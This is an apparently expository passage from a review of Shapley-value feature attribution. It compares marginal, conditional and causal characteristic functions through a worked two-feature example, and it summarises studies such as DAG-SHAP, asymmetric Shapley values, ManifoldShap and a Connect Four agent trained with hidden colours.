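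Their experiment on outliers is harder to dismiss because the correct explanation is known from how they generated the data. They created 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy copies of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features copied the opposite value. A detector identified the outliers perfectly, and a correct explanation should give its five largest scores to those five features. A quarter of the marginal explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level, rising to two-thirds at the highest. Conditional explanations failed far less often at every noise level.

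The marginal explanations failed because combining values from different data points produces new outliers, which the detector flags. This is close to a worst case, since the detector is designed to flag combinations that do not normally occur. But fraud and intrusion detectors are designed to do the same, and their users often want explanations.

In a third experiment, Frye and colleagues tested whether conditional scores measure how informative a feature is. They predicted whether people had taken LSD based on their use of ten other drugs, and trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of those ten features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature closely matched its average conditional score in a single fixed model. So the 0.4 for x₂ in the running example is reasonable as a measure of information, because knowing x₂ helps someone predict the output even though the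 model never uses it.

### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither the marginal nor the conditional function is right in general. They recommend the marginal function for understanding a particular model and the conditional function for learning about the relationships in the data. They tried each function in a setting meant to represent one of these aims.

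In the first setting, credit, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one at a time in ranked order. The predicted odds of default fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking.

This result was almost guaranteed, because the log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, and a feature's marginal score in a linear model is exactly the change from replacing that feature with its average. In the running example, replacing x₁ with 0 lowers the output by 1, while replacing x₂ does nothing, so an applicant who changed x₂ because of its score of 0.4 would not affect the output. The experiment shows that conditional scores are a poor guide to changing a model's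 output, but not that applicants could really change one feature and leave the others alone.

The second setting was biology. Chen and colleagues took measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. A lasso tends to keep only one gene from a correlated group, and that gene may not be the one that affects the response.

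Ranking genes by average conditional score recovered more of the 40 true genes than ranking them by marginal score, at every position in the list. Both rankings did better than chance. The conditional function helped because it moved some credit from genes the lasso had kept to correlated genes the lasso had dropped.

Respecting the dependence gives credit to every correlated gene, including those with no effect on the response. In the running example, x₂ scores 0.4 whether it is a real cause that the model missed or an irrelevant feature correlated with x₁. An explanation that is "true to the data" therefore reflects associations in the data, and a biologist would still have to test the top genes in the laboratory.

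Chen and colleagues also found that an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated genes, recovered more true genes than the lasso when both used marginal scores. It was about as effective as the lasso with conditional scores. Fitting it took seconds, while calculating the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop. Someone who wants credit spread across correlated features can change the model instead of the characteristic function, at least if the model exists only to study the data, but a bank cannot do this when it has to explain a loan decision its model has already made.

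Bias audits are harder to classify as questions about the model or about the data. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years among 25,535 people in a US health survey, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index still received substantial credit in the conditional scores because it was correlated with features the model used. They suggest that the same effect could reveal a model's indirect reliance on an excluded sensitive feature. Sundararajan and Najmi had treated such credit as a defect that could mislead an auditor. Both are right, and an auditor probably needs both sets of scores, since a feature with a large conditional score and a marginal score of zero is likely to be getting its credit through correlation with other features. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that checking which inputs correlate with the sensitive feature would also work.

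They hope that future work will remove the dilemma by rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors, for which the two functions agree. The running example shows one difficulty, which is that the data can fit more than one set of factors. If we write x₂ as 0.8x₁ plus independent noise, x₁ gets the whole score of 1. If we instead write x₁ as 0.8x₂ plus independent noise, x₂ gets 0.8 and the noise gets 0.2. Choosing between them requires outside knowledge about which feature comes first. The conditional Shapley values of 0.6 and 0.4 are the average of these two answers, with the noise credited to x₁.

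### Faults that remain on both sides

Kumar and colleagues describe the choice as a "catch-22". In their view, each function has faults that no choice of application removes.

The conditional function is hard to estimate, and its scores depend on which features the developer lists, as in the earlier example of the duplicated degree. If we add an exact copy of x₂ to the running example, the conditional score of x₁ falls from 0.6 to 0.47, and x₂ and its copy get 0.27 each. The two columns that the model does not use now have a higher combined score than the one it does use. The marginal scores are 1, 0 and 0, so this criticism does not apply to them.

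Kumar and colleagues argue against the marginal function with the example of a model that has three inputs, X₁, X₂ and their product X₃ = X₁X₂. Developers often add such products to help a model capture interactions. When X₁ and X₂ are known and X₃ is missing, the marginal function takes X₃ from another row. The model can then receive inputs such as 2, 3 and −1, which are impossible because 2 × 3 is 6. If X₁ and X₂ are independent with means of zero, X₃ is uncorrelated with both, so a developer who checked only the correlations would miss the problem.

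Some of their objections apply even when the features are independent and the two functions agree. If a model multiplies several independent features with means of zero, every coalition except the full one is worth 0, so all features get equal scores whatever their values. In another example, the model is f = 2 − (x − 1)², and its only input, x, has a standard normal distribution. The average output is 0, and a person with x = 1 gets the maximum output of 2, so x scores 2. Seeing a positive score for an above-average value, the person might try to raise x further, which would lower the output. This also limits the lesson of the credit experiment, because marginal scores identify features that matter relative to the average, but in a nonlinear model they don't necessarily show which way to change them.

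Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of feature importance. Chen and colleagues reply that having two functions is not a flaw if each suits a different purpose. This answers the complaint about having two functions, but not the complaints about each one. For example, a bank that rightly wants its explanations to be true to its model will still get marginal scores that depend on impossible inputs.

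### Must similar models have similar explanations?

The second model in the running example had almost the same outputs as f = x₁ but very different marginal scores. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, prove when this can happen. They measure the distance between two models by the root-mean-square difference between their outputs over the real data distribution. They measure the distance between two sets of explanations in the same way, adding up the squared differences for all features. For conditional Shapley values, they prove that

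distance between explanations ≤ distance between models

If two models agree on real data, their conditional explanations must be the same, and if they nearly agree, their explanations must be close. The bound on the difference between explanations is an average over inputs, so the scores for a rare input can still differ a lot.

For the marginal function, the answer depends on where the hybrid inputs fall. Their theorem has three parts:

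- Suppose every region that has zero probability in the real data also has zero probability among the hybrids. Two models that agree on real data then have the same marginal explanations.
- Suppose some hybrids fall where real data have zero probability. Models that agree on all real data are then certain to share their marginal explanations only if every model that outputs zero on the real data has marginal scores of zero. The paper gives an example in which this fails.
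- Even when exact agreement does guarantee equal explanations, near agreement may not. For the Shapley value, no multiple of the distance between models limits the distance between marginal explanations if, for some pair of features i and j, the quantity below can be arbitrarily large.

[ P(Xᵢ in A) × P(Xⱼ in B) / P(Xᵢ in A and Xⱼ in B) ] × [ P(Xᵢ in A) + P(Xⱼ in B) ]

Here A and B are any sets of values that occur together with positive probability. The first bracket compares how often hybrids and real data fall in the same region.

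In the running example, two models that agree exactly on real data have the same marginal explanations, because the normal distribution gives every region some probability. But two models can be as close as we like on real data and still have marginal explanations that are far apart. If A is all values above some number a, and B is all values below −a, then as a grows, real data become rare in that region much faster than hybrids do, and the quantity grows without limit. If the correlation were 1, even models that agreed exactly on real data could have different marginal explanations, as f = x₁ and f = x₂ would.

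Marginal explanations are stable under a different measure of distance, which compares the models' outputs on hybrids as well as real data. But developers usually test models only on real data, so they would not normally know whether two models are close by this measure.

Two models that fit the data almost equally well can have different marginal scores, which matters for companies that retrain their models regularly. Miroshnikov and colleagues give an example with three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, that each have a mean of zero. Because x₁ and x₂ are nearly identical, the models x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and 2x₁ + x₃ fit the data almost equally well. For an input with every feature equal to 1, the marginal scores are (1, 1, 1) for the first model and (2, 0, 1) for the second. The conditional scores are close to (1, 1, 1) for both.

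A lender that moved from the first model to the second might have to give customers different reasons for nearly identical decisions. But the second formula no longer uses x₂, and stable conditional scores would hide that change. The theorem makes this trade-off precise but doesn't settle it. If an explanation must be the same for all models that give the same outputs on real data, it can't also show how their formulas differ.

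Miroshnikov and colleagues propose grouping dependent features and treating each group as a single player. If the groups are independent of each other, the marginal and conditional functions are equal for every coalition of groups, and the marginal scores also become stable. In the running example, x₁ and x₂ would form one group with a score of 1 under both functions, but that score would not show which of the two features the model uses.

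### Restricting the marginal average to realistic inputs

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, try to keep the advantages of both functions. Two of them had worked with Janzing on the original defence of the marginal function. They still regard setting the known features as the right operation, but they average only over inputs in a region Z where the model's behaviour matters, such as the data manifold:

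v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z ]

Their method, ManifoldShap, also works with interventions on features in the world. In the simpler case, the do-operator gives the marginal function. One can then compute v(S) by drawing hybrids as usual, discarding those outside Z and averaging the model's outputs for the rest. Alternatively, a classifier ĝ can estimate whether an input belongs to Z, and v(S) is then the average of f × ĝ divided by the average of ĝ.

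Two models that agree everywhere in Z have the same scores, so the kind of manipulation in the census experiment cannot change the scores if it alters the model only outside Z. Taufiq and colleagues also report that their scores respond less to changes in the feature distribution than those of other methods that stay on the manifold.

In the running example, let Z contain the inputs in which x₁ and x₂ differ by less than 2, which covers 99.8% of real cases. The second model adds its 10 points only outside Z, so it now gets the same scores as f = x₁, which are 0.86 for x₁ and 0.14 for x₂. The unused feature x₂ gets some credit again because setting it to 1 excludes every hybrid in which x₁ is below −1. This violates the dummy property, which Taufiq and colleagues call sensitivity and list as desirable.

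The scores also depend on how strictly one defines "realistic". If x₁ and x₂ may differ by less than 1, the region covers 89% of real cases and the scores become 0.64 and 0.36. As the permitted difference shrinks towards zero, both scores approach 0.5. The compromise therefore still requires a choice, now of a boundary rather than between two functions. It may still be an improvement, since a generous boundary removes the worst hybrids and leaves little credit for unused features. Anyone who publishes such scores should state the boundary they used.

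Yeh and co-workers earlier proposed multiplying each model output by the probability density of its input, so that unlikely inputs count for less. Taufiq and colleagues show that the resulting scores explain this product rather than the model itself. For two independent standard normal features and f = exp(x₁²/2), multiplying by the density cancels x₁ and leaves a function of x₂ alone. The method then gives x₁ a score of zero, although x₁ is the only feature the model uses.

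### Two papers from February 2026

Researchers disagree even about which function is standard. In February 2026, Olsen and Christensen wrote that the conditional version "has become standard in Shapley value-based explainability" and left the marginal version out of their comparison. In *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, first posted the same month and revised in October, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) state that "the marginal perspective has proven dominant over the original, conditional one".

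Whitehouse and colleagues give three reasons: the causal interpretation from Janzing and colleagues, the marginal function's later support from the researchers who introduced SHAP, and its use in the most popular software. The last is good evidence of common practice, because most people who compute Shapley values use that software. The conditional function seems to be standard mainly among researchers who work on estimating it.

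Their paper also departs from the division that Chen and colleagues proposed. It applies the marginal function to the true average outcome for each combination of features, not to a trained model's output. The aim is to explain the world, for example which of a patient's characteristics matter for a medical outcome. Under the earlier advice, that aim would call for the conditional function.

Replacing the model with the true average outcome does not solve the problem of impossible inputs. Whitehouse and colleagues have to assume that hybrids and real data occupy the same regions, and that hybrids are not too much more common than real data in any of them. The second condition, which they describe as mild, holds for two standard normal features only if their correlation is weaker than 0.5, so the running example violates it.

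## Characteristic functions that use a causal graph

The marginal characteristic function describes a change to the numbers entered into a model, whereas a causal characteristic function describes a change in the world, which may also change other features. If a loan applicant gets a better-paid job, for example, their savings will probably grow too, and both changes affect the score.

The definition is

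v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

These characteristic functions use the do-operator to set the real features in S to x's values, whereas Janzing and colleagues applied it to the model's inputs. A temperature of 30 degrees in Washington is good evidence that it is summer, but heating the city to 30 degrees in January would not change the season.

The developer needs a causal graph to work out which features respond when one is set. The graph has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Setting a feature removes only the arrows that point into it, because its usual causes no longer determine its value. The feature's effects therefore respond, while its causes keep their original distribution.

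### One model under three graphs

Take the model f = x₁ again, with two standard normal features, a correlation of 0.8 and the input (1, 1). Only v({x₂}) depends on the graph:

| Graph | Effect of setting x₂ to 1 | v({x₂}) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | none on x₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a hidden common cause drives both | none on x₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ causes x₁ | raises the mean of x₁ to 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

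The model, the data and the prediction are the same in every row, so the explanations differ only because the graphs differ. More data on x₁ and x₂ would not help in choosing between the rows, because all three graphs can produce the same joint distribution.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use a mirror image of this example to argue for the causal function. They add a fourth case, in which the two features influence each other, as obesity and sleep apnoea may. The scores in this case are again 0.6 and 0.4.

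### Direct and indirect effects

Heskes and colleagues split each marginal contribution into two parts. When feature i joins coalition S, the developer first enters its value into the model and leaves the distribution of the other missing features alone. The resulting change is the direct effect. Then those features respond to i, and the further change is the indirect effect:

direct = E[ f(x_S, x_i, X_rest) | do(X_S = x_S) ] − v(S)

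indirect = v(S ∪ {i}) − E[ f(x_S, x_i, X_rest) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Both kinds occur in the lender's example where a degree leads to a job in three cases out of four. If the degree joins the empty coalition, it directly raises the score from 10 to 12, and the likely job then raises it to 18. If the job is already known, the degree adds 6 points directly and none indirectly. Averaging over these two orders gives the degree an attribution of 7, made up of 4 direct points and 3 indirect ones. The job's attribution of 3 is all direct.

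The degree's direct part equals its score under the baseline function, so the 3 indirect points are exactly the credit that shifts from the job to the degree when the graph is used. The split also makes credit for features the model does not use less misleading. In the last row of the three-graph table, the 0.4 for x₂ is entirely indirect, which shows that x₂ matters only through x₁. One can split conditional scores in the same way, but the "indirect" part may then run from an effect back to its cause.

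### Working from a partial ordering

Requiring a complete causal model is "hardly realistic", as Heskes and colleagues admit. Their implementation needs only groups of features in causal order, plus a judgement about why the features within each group are correlated. Known features can change the distribution of missing features in later groups, but never in earlier ones. Within a group, the rule depends on the judgement:

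- If a hidden common cause explains the correlation, known features do not affect missing ones in the same group.
- If the features influence each other, the developer draws the missing ones from their distribution given the known ones.

If all features go into one group, the first rule gives the marginal function and the second gives the conditional function. So anyone who uses either function to describe interventions in the world implicitly assumes a causal structure.

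To illustrate the method, Heskes and colleagues trained an ensemble of decision trees on bike rentals in Washington in 2011 and 2012. In their causal order, the long-term trend came first, then the season, then the weather. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13 degrees and the model predicted about 6,100 and 6,200 rentals, which is fairly low for October and high for December. The marginal scores were almost identical on both days, with most of the credit going to temperature. The causal scores split the credit between temperature and season, and differed from one day to the other.

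The causal explanation seems more natural, and Heskes and colleagues support it with psychological research on how people compare events with what is normal in context, but they did not test it on users. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test on simulated data with known causal effects. Among features with no causes of their own, causal Shapley values gave nearly the right ranking, while conditional scores did much worse. This was a best case, because the method had the true graph and equations.

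### Changing the orderings instead

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) keeps the conditional characteristic function but changes the weights on the feature orderings. Its main version gives equal weight to every ordering that places known causes before their effects, and zero weight to the rest. A developer who knows only one causal relationship can include it without specifying the others.

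If there are no hidden common causes, these orderings make the conditional and causal functions equivalent, because an effect never joins a coalition before its causes. The scores still differ from ordinary causal Shapley values:

| Graph | Causal Shapley values (x₁, x₂) | Asymmetric Shapley values (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| a hidden common cause drives both | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 |
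| x₂ causes x₁ | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.8 |

In the last row, x₂ always comes first and gets a score of 0.8. In the middle row, neither feature causes the other, so both orderings count and the scores are the ordinary conditional ones. Heskes and colleagues regard using conditional scores here as a mistake, since changing x₂ would not change x₁.

Asymmetric Shapley values satisfy efficiency, linearity and the null-player property, but not symmetry. Frye and colleagues think symmetry is often undesirable. If one feature completely determines another, the two carry the same information and symmetry forces them to share the credit equally, although a user may want to credit only the cause.

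Without symmetry, scores can depend on a causal arrow that has no effect, as Heskes and colleagues show with a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary features is 1. Suppose the features are independent and each is 1 half the time. For the input (0, 0), the output is 0 and the average is 1/2. Knowing either feature alone leaves the average at 1/2, so each scores −1/4. If the developer adds an arrow from x₁ to x₂ with a strength of zero, the asymmetric scores change to 0 for x₁ and −1/2 for x₂, although the model and the data are the same. The causal Shapley values stay at −1/4 each.

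Choosing the ordering can also be useful. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which people in a census earned more than $50,000. When they placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, the average score for sex rose from fairly small to the largest. Sex predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, so it receives credit for what those features contribute when it is placed before them.

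They also reversed the causal order to test for discrimination in simulated university admissions. Men and women applied to departments at different rates, which the researchers treated as a legitimate influence on admission. When department comes before gender in the order, gender's score measures only what gender adds once the department is known. The score was close to zero for the fair data, but not for a second dataset in which unreported referrals favoured men. Ordinary Shapley values gave gender some credit in both cases, so they could not distinguish the fair data from the unfair data.

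### Intervening on single arrows

Setting a feature's value changes everything the feature affects at once. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes DAG-SHAP, which instead treats each arrow in the graph as a separate player, including the arrows from features to the model's output. Intervening on an arrow fixes the value that passes along it without changing what the same feature passes along its other arrows. In every ordering, the arrows into a feature come before the arrows out of it. A feature's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing arrows.

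The lender's example has three arrows and three valid orderings:

| Ordering | Degree → job | Degree → score | Job → score |
|---|---|---|---|
| degree → job, degree → score, job → score | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| degree → job, job → score, degree → score | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| degree → score, degree → job, job → score | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| average | 4 | 4.33 | 1.67 |

In the first row, the degree at first affects only the chance of a job, which is worth 3 points (3/4 of 4). Using the degree in the score as well adds 5 points, which is 2 points plus 3/4 of the 4-point bonus. Fixing the job then raises the expected score from 18 to 20.

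The degree receives 8.33 and the job 1.67, compared with 7 and 3 under causal Shapley values, and 8 and 2 if the degree must come before the job. Sun and colleagues object that causal Shapley values credit an effect with influence it inherited from its cause, and that asymmetric orderings never credit a cause for interacting with its effects. In the second row of the table, the degree does get such credit, because it reaches the score after the job is fixed and receives the whole bonus.

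One example in the DAG-SHAP paper is less convincing. Let x₁ be uniform between 0 and 1, let x₂ be x₁ plus another variable uniform between 0 and 1, and let f be the larger of x₁ and x₂. For the input (1, 2), the paper reports causal Shapley values of 0.75 and 1.25, and DAG-SHAP scores of 1.5 and 0.5. It favors the second pair because x₁ also affects x₂. These figures are calculated with the empty coalition's value set to 0. If that value is instead the average prediction, which is 1, the causal Shapley values are 0.25 and 0.75, and DAG-SHAP gives both features 0.5.

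In their experiments, Sun and colleagues measured the average absolute difference between each method's scores and a benchmark. Lower values are better:

| Data | Model | DAG-SHAP | Causal | Asymmetric | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | neural network | 6.84 | 58.75 | 78.92 | 19.80 | 31.02 |
| Simulated | trees | 4.21 | 33.98 | 94.09 | 21.30 | 32.15 |
| Census income | neural network | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
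| Census income | trees | 0.40 | 0.52 | 2.11 | 0.59 | 1.59 |
| Wages | neural network | 0.08 | 0.52 | 1.76 | 0.27 | 2.44 |
| Wages | trees | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

DAG-SHAP scores best in every comparison, but the benchmark makes this almost inevitable. To build the benchmark, the researchers split each cause into copies with one outgoing arrow each, computed asymmetric causal scores for the copies, and added up the scores. The copies play the same role as DAG-SHAP's arrows. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm estimates its own definition well and how far other definitions depart from it, but not that DAG-SHAP's explanations are more useful.

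### When the graph is wrong or unknown

The main objection to all these methods is that developers rarely know the graph. Frye and colleagues note that datasets often have hundreds or thousands of features, and warn that assuming incorrect causal relationships would cancel the benefits of their approach. *cc-Shapley* (2026) adds that the usual assumption of uncorrelated hidden influences is typically an oversimplification. Even with the right graph, hidden common causes can make the effect of an intervention impossible to calculate from observed data. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025), which applies a similar function to real outcomes instead of predictions, therefore checks each coalition for this problem.

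How much damage does a wrong graph do? Michiels and colleagues measured it for their own method, a version of Integrated Gradients that follows a causal graph. The task was to find the genes that drive cell development in a simulation, on a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one 100. They then corrupted the arrows among those genes:

| Share of arrows | Removed | Reversed | False arrows added |
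|---|---|---|---|
| none | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| 25% | 93.3 | 78.6 | 96.4 |
| 50% | 89.5 | 61.8 | 95.4 |
| 75% | 70.4 | 50.7 | 93.9 |

Reversed arrows did the most harm and false arrows hardly any, probably because the method learned that the false arrows had zero strength. The numbers may not carry over to Shapley values, but the pattern is plausible for causal Shapley values, which also ignore an arrow of zero strength. False arrows can still do harm when there is a hidden common cause. In the three-graph example, the correlation that the hidden cause produces would give a false arrow from x₂ to x₁ a nonzero strength and move 0.4 points to x₂.

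One reply is that a partial ordering is often enough, and some orderings are beyond dispute, such as age before education and earlier measurements before later ones. Frye and colleagues used time order to explain a network that detects epileptic seizures from one-second brain recordings with 178 time steps. The asymmetric scores fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, so the later steps added little new information. Ordinary Shapley values spread the credit over the whole recording.

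Another reply is to learn the graph from data. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the PC algorithm, which starts with links between all variables, removes the link between any two that are independent once others are known, and then works out the direction of some of the remaining links. The algorithm can't tell which graph is right in the three-graph example, because the data don't show the direction of a single link between two correlated features. It also assumes that there are no hidden causes, which rules out the middle graph.

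Ng and colleagues also multiply each feature's contributions by its estimated causal effect on the real outcome, then rescale the scores so they sum to the right total. In one simulation, smoking and stress caused both lung cancer and coffee drinking. Coffee drinking scored 1.95 with Kernel SHAP and 0 with their method. Zero is the right score if the question is what causes cancer. But the method always gives zero to a feature with no causal path to the outcome, even if the model relies on it heavily, so an auditor could fail to notice that a model uses coffee drinking.

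On real data, the gain over Kernel SHAP was very small. Ng and colleagues added features to a model in ranked order and measured how well it separated patients with irritable bowel syndrome from others. Their method scored 0.859 and Kernel SHAP 0.855, with standard deviations above 0.02 over five runs. Asymmetric Shapley values based on a learned graph scored 0.823. Ng and colleagues leave combining several candidate graphs to future work, but doing so would at least show users which attributions depend on the direction of an uncertain arrow.

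## Models that accept partial input directly

The baseline, marginal, conditional and causal characteristic functions all start from a trained model that needs complete inputs. A developer can instead use a model that accepts partial input and take v(S) directly from its output. The developer then doesn't have to choose replacement values for the missing features, but the model's training determines how it behaves without them.

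### One model for each coalition

The most direct approach is to train a separate model on every subset of the features, as Štrumbelj and his co-authors did in 2009. A coalition's worth is the prediction of the model that uses only the features in that coalition. Every model runs on real rows, so off-manifold inputs never arise. However, ten features require 1,024 models.

Retraining also changes what the scores explain, because each coalition's worth comes from a different model. The scores then describe a family of models rather than the one in use. The earlier example had the model f = x₁, two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.8, and the input (1, 1). If the real outcome equals x₂ on average, the model is faulty, and new regressions fitted to the outcome would predict 0.8 from x₁ alone and 1 from x₂ alone. With 0 for the empty coalition and the existing model's prediction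 for the full one, x₁ scores 0.4 and x₂ scores 0.6, so most of the credit goes to a feature that the model in use ignores.

Retraining and the conditional characteristic function agree when the model in use is as good as the data allow. Frye and colleagues show this for a classifier whose predicted probabilities are exactly right. Averaging them over all cases that share the known features gives the true probability of the outcome y given those features:

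E[ P(y | X) | X_S = x_S ] = P(y | x_S)

A perfectly trained model that sees only the features in S would output the same number. This explains why retraining closely matched the conditional scores in the drug-use experiment. Retraining is therefore a reasonable way to learn which features carry information about the outcome, but it is poor at finding a particular model's mistakes.

### Connect Four with hidden colours

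Wäldchen and colleagues replaced the many models with one neural network that learned to play Connect Four with part of the information hidden. Two players take turns dropping coloured pieces into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. They chose a game because a random arrangement of pieces can still be a valid position, as long as both players have equal numbers, whereas random pixels almost never form a photograph. Hiding scattered pixels in a photograph would also remove little information, since a network could infer them from their neighbours.

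The features are the colours of the pieces. The network's input is three grids of zeros and ones, which mark the red pieces, the blue pieces and the free fields. To hide a piece's colour, the researchers set its entries in the first two grids to zero and leave the third unchanged. The input therefore always shows which moves are legal, even when it doesn't show who owns a piece.

They trained three agents by letting each play against itself, using a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO. One agent always saw every colour. For the second, the program hid a random share of the colours on every turn, up to a maximum of 50%. For the third, the maximum was 100%. Each agent then played against Monte Carlo tree search, a program that simulates many games before it chooses a move. These are the agents' win rates over 1,000 games at each level of difficulty:

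| Simulations allowed | Full information | Up to 50% hidden | Up to 100% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.972 | 0.793 | 0.684 |
| 1,000 | 0.936 | 0.66 | 0.469 |
| 2,000 | 0.91 | 0.497 | 0.328 |

Learning to cope with hidden colours clearly made the agents weaker. The researchers also tested the agents on a 41-move game between two perfect players. The first two agents predicted 39 of the moves and the third only 29. The 50% agent was still too strong for the researchers, and they used it for most of the study. But a developer who wanted the best player would deploy the full-information agent, which an explanation of the 50% agent would not describe.

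The characteristic function comes from the network's policy output, which gives a probability for each possible move. Let a* be the agent's most likely move when it sees the whole board. Then

v(S) = P( a* | only the colours in S are visible )

The network also estimates who will win, which would give another characteristic function, but the researchers preferred the output that actually chooses the moves.

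This v also reflects how the agent plays when it is uncertain, so it is not an average of what the agent would do with full information. Suppose the right move is column 2 or column 6, depending on one hidden colour, and both cases are equally likely. The conditional average would give each column a probability of 1/2. An agent that can't see the colour may do better with a safe move in column 4, and would then give column 2 a probability near zero.

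Wäldchen and colleagues estimated the Shapley values by permutation sampling. The 50% agent was never trained on boards with more than half the colours hidden, so they counted a piece's contribution only in orderings where at least half of the colours came before it. These partial Shapley values satisfy symmetry, linearity and the null-player property, but not efficiency. They drew about 26,500 orderings, aiming for an error below 0.01. Since a change in probability can range from −1 to 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error of only 0.02 with that many orderings.

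The paper's general definition of the Shapley value also omits the factor 1/d. It weights each contribution only by 1/C(d − 1, |S|), where C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of coalitions of size |S| among the other features. Scores computed from this definition would be d times too large. The formula used for sampling is correct, so the error does not affect the results.

The partial Shapley values were tested on positions where the reason for a move is obvious. The test used 500 boards on which the 50% agent assigned a probability of at least 90% to a winning move. The three pieces that the move completes to a line of four should have the highest partial Shapley values. On at least 75% of the boards, two or more of the three pieces with the highest values belonged to the winning line.

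They then held a tournament between attribution methods, in which each method had to help the 50% agent win. The method first explained the move that the agent would make with the full board. The program then revealed the half of the colours with the highest scores, and the agent used those to choose its move. The researchers had checked that the agent generally plays better when it sees more colours. Many existing tests instead blank out pixels and measure how much a classifier's output changes, but an attribution method can exploit such a test. In one published example, masks optimised to preserve the label "bird" produced a bird's head that was not in the photograph.

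Each pair of methods played 1,000 games. Three methods did best, with similar results: DeepShap (a fast approximation of Shapley values based on reference inputs), guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) and an optimiser that searches for a small sufficient coalition. Plain gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and the related Deep Taylor method did worse. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, came last.

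On the 500 boards, DeepShap, guided backpropagation, plain gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation were all much better at finding the winning line than sampled Shapley values, even though the network had learned to handle the partial inputs that Shapley values require.

The likely cause is the agents' behaviour when more than half the colours are hidden. On many of these boards, the output of the 100% agent was essentially random. Hardly any move is clearly right, and the training gave the agent too little incentive to spread its probability evenly. Ordinary Shapley values give every coalition size the same total weight, so about half of each score comes from these boards. Leaving these boards out improved the scores for both agents, which is consistent with this explanation. The test may also favour methods that use only small changes to the full board, where the winning line matters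 most.

Wäldchen and colleagues conclude that training on partial input is not enough if the objective is poorly defined when little is known. They suggest training a network to predict the value of a position, since "a 50% chance of winning" is a sensible estimate even for an agent that sees no colours. For classifiers, they suggest adding an "I don't know" answer that is penalised less than a wrong one.

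### Surrogates that imitate a finished model

A developer who can't change the original model can train a second one to imitate it on partial inputs. Frye and colleagues call this second model a surrogate. Training repeatedly takes a row of data, draws a random coalition with the Shapley weights, and replaces all other features with −1, a value that never occurs in the data. The surrogate g then learns to reproduce the original model's prediction for the complete row by minimising

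E[ ( f(X) − g(X_S) )² ]

Like Richman and Wüthrich's insurance network, the surrogate therefore estimates the conditional characteristic function, so it does not avoid the choice between characteristic functions.

A surrogate differs from retraining because it learns from the model's predictions instead of real outcomes. For the faulty model f = x₁, a surrogate would give the conditional scores of 0.6 for x₁ and 0.4 for x₂, so the only feature the model uses ranks first. Retraining gives the reverse scores.

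Frye and colleagues compared their surrogate with a generative model that fills in missing features, and with marginal sampling. The table gives the average squared difference between the original prediction and the estimate of v(S), which cannot reach zero. The best possible value was computable only for the drug data:

| Data | Marginal sampling | Generative model | Surrogate | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
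| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | – |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | – |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | – |

The surrogate was the most accurate on every dataset and used roughly a tenth as many model evaluations as the generative model. But each new model needs its own surrogate, whereas one generative model can be reused for every model trained on the same data.

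FastSHAP, introduced by Jethani and co-workers, also trains a network to produce the Shapley values. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this explainer network as minimising the same weighted squared error as KernelSHAP, but averaged over many inputs. Once trained, it can explain a new input in a single pass. A final adjustment shifts its scores so that they add up to v(N) − v(∅). The values of v it learns from can come from a surrogate, which is itself an approximation, so errors in either network can affect the scores.

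A correction can also be much smaller than a new network. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) studies the systematic shift in predictions caused by blanking out parts of an input. One image classifier correctly found a brain tumour in a scan, but switched to "healthy" after the researchers blacked out irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible. Shapley values computed from such outputs would make the irrelevant regions look like evidence of a tumour.

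Their method, MCal, leaves the classifier unchanged and applies a linear transformation to its output scores:

corrected scores = W × scores + b

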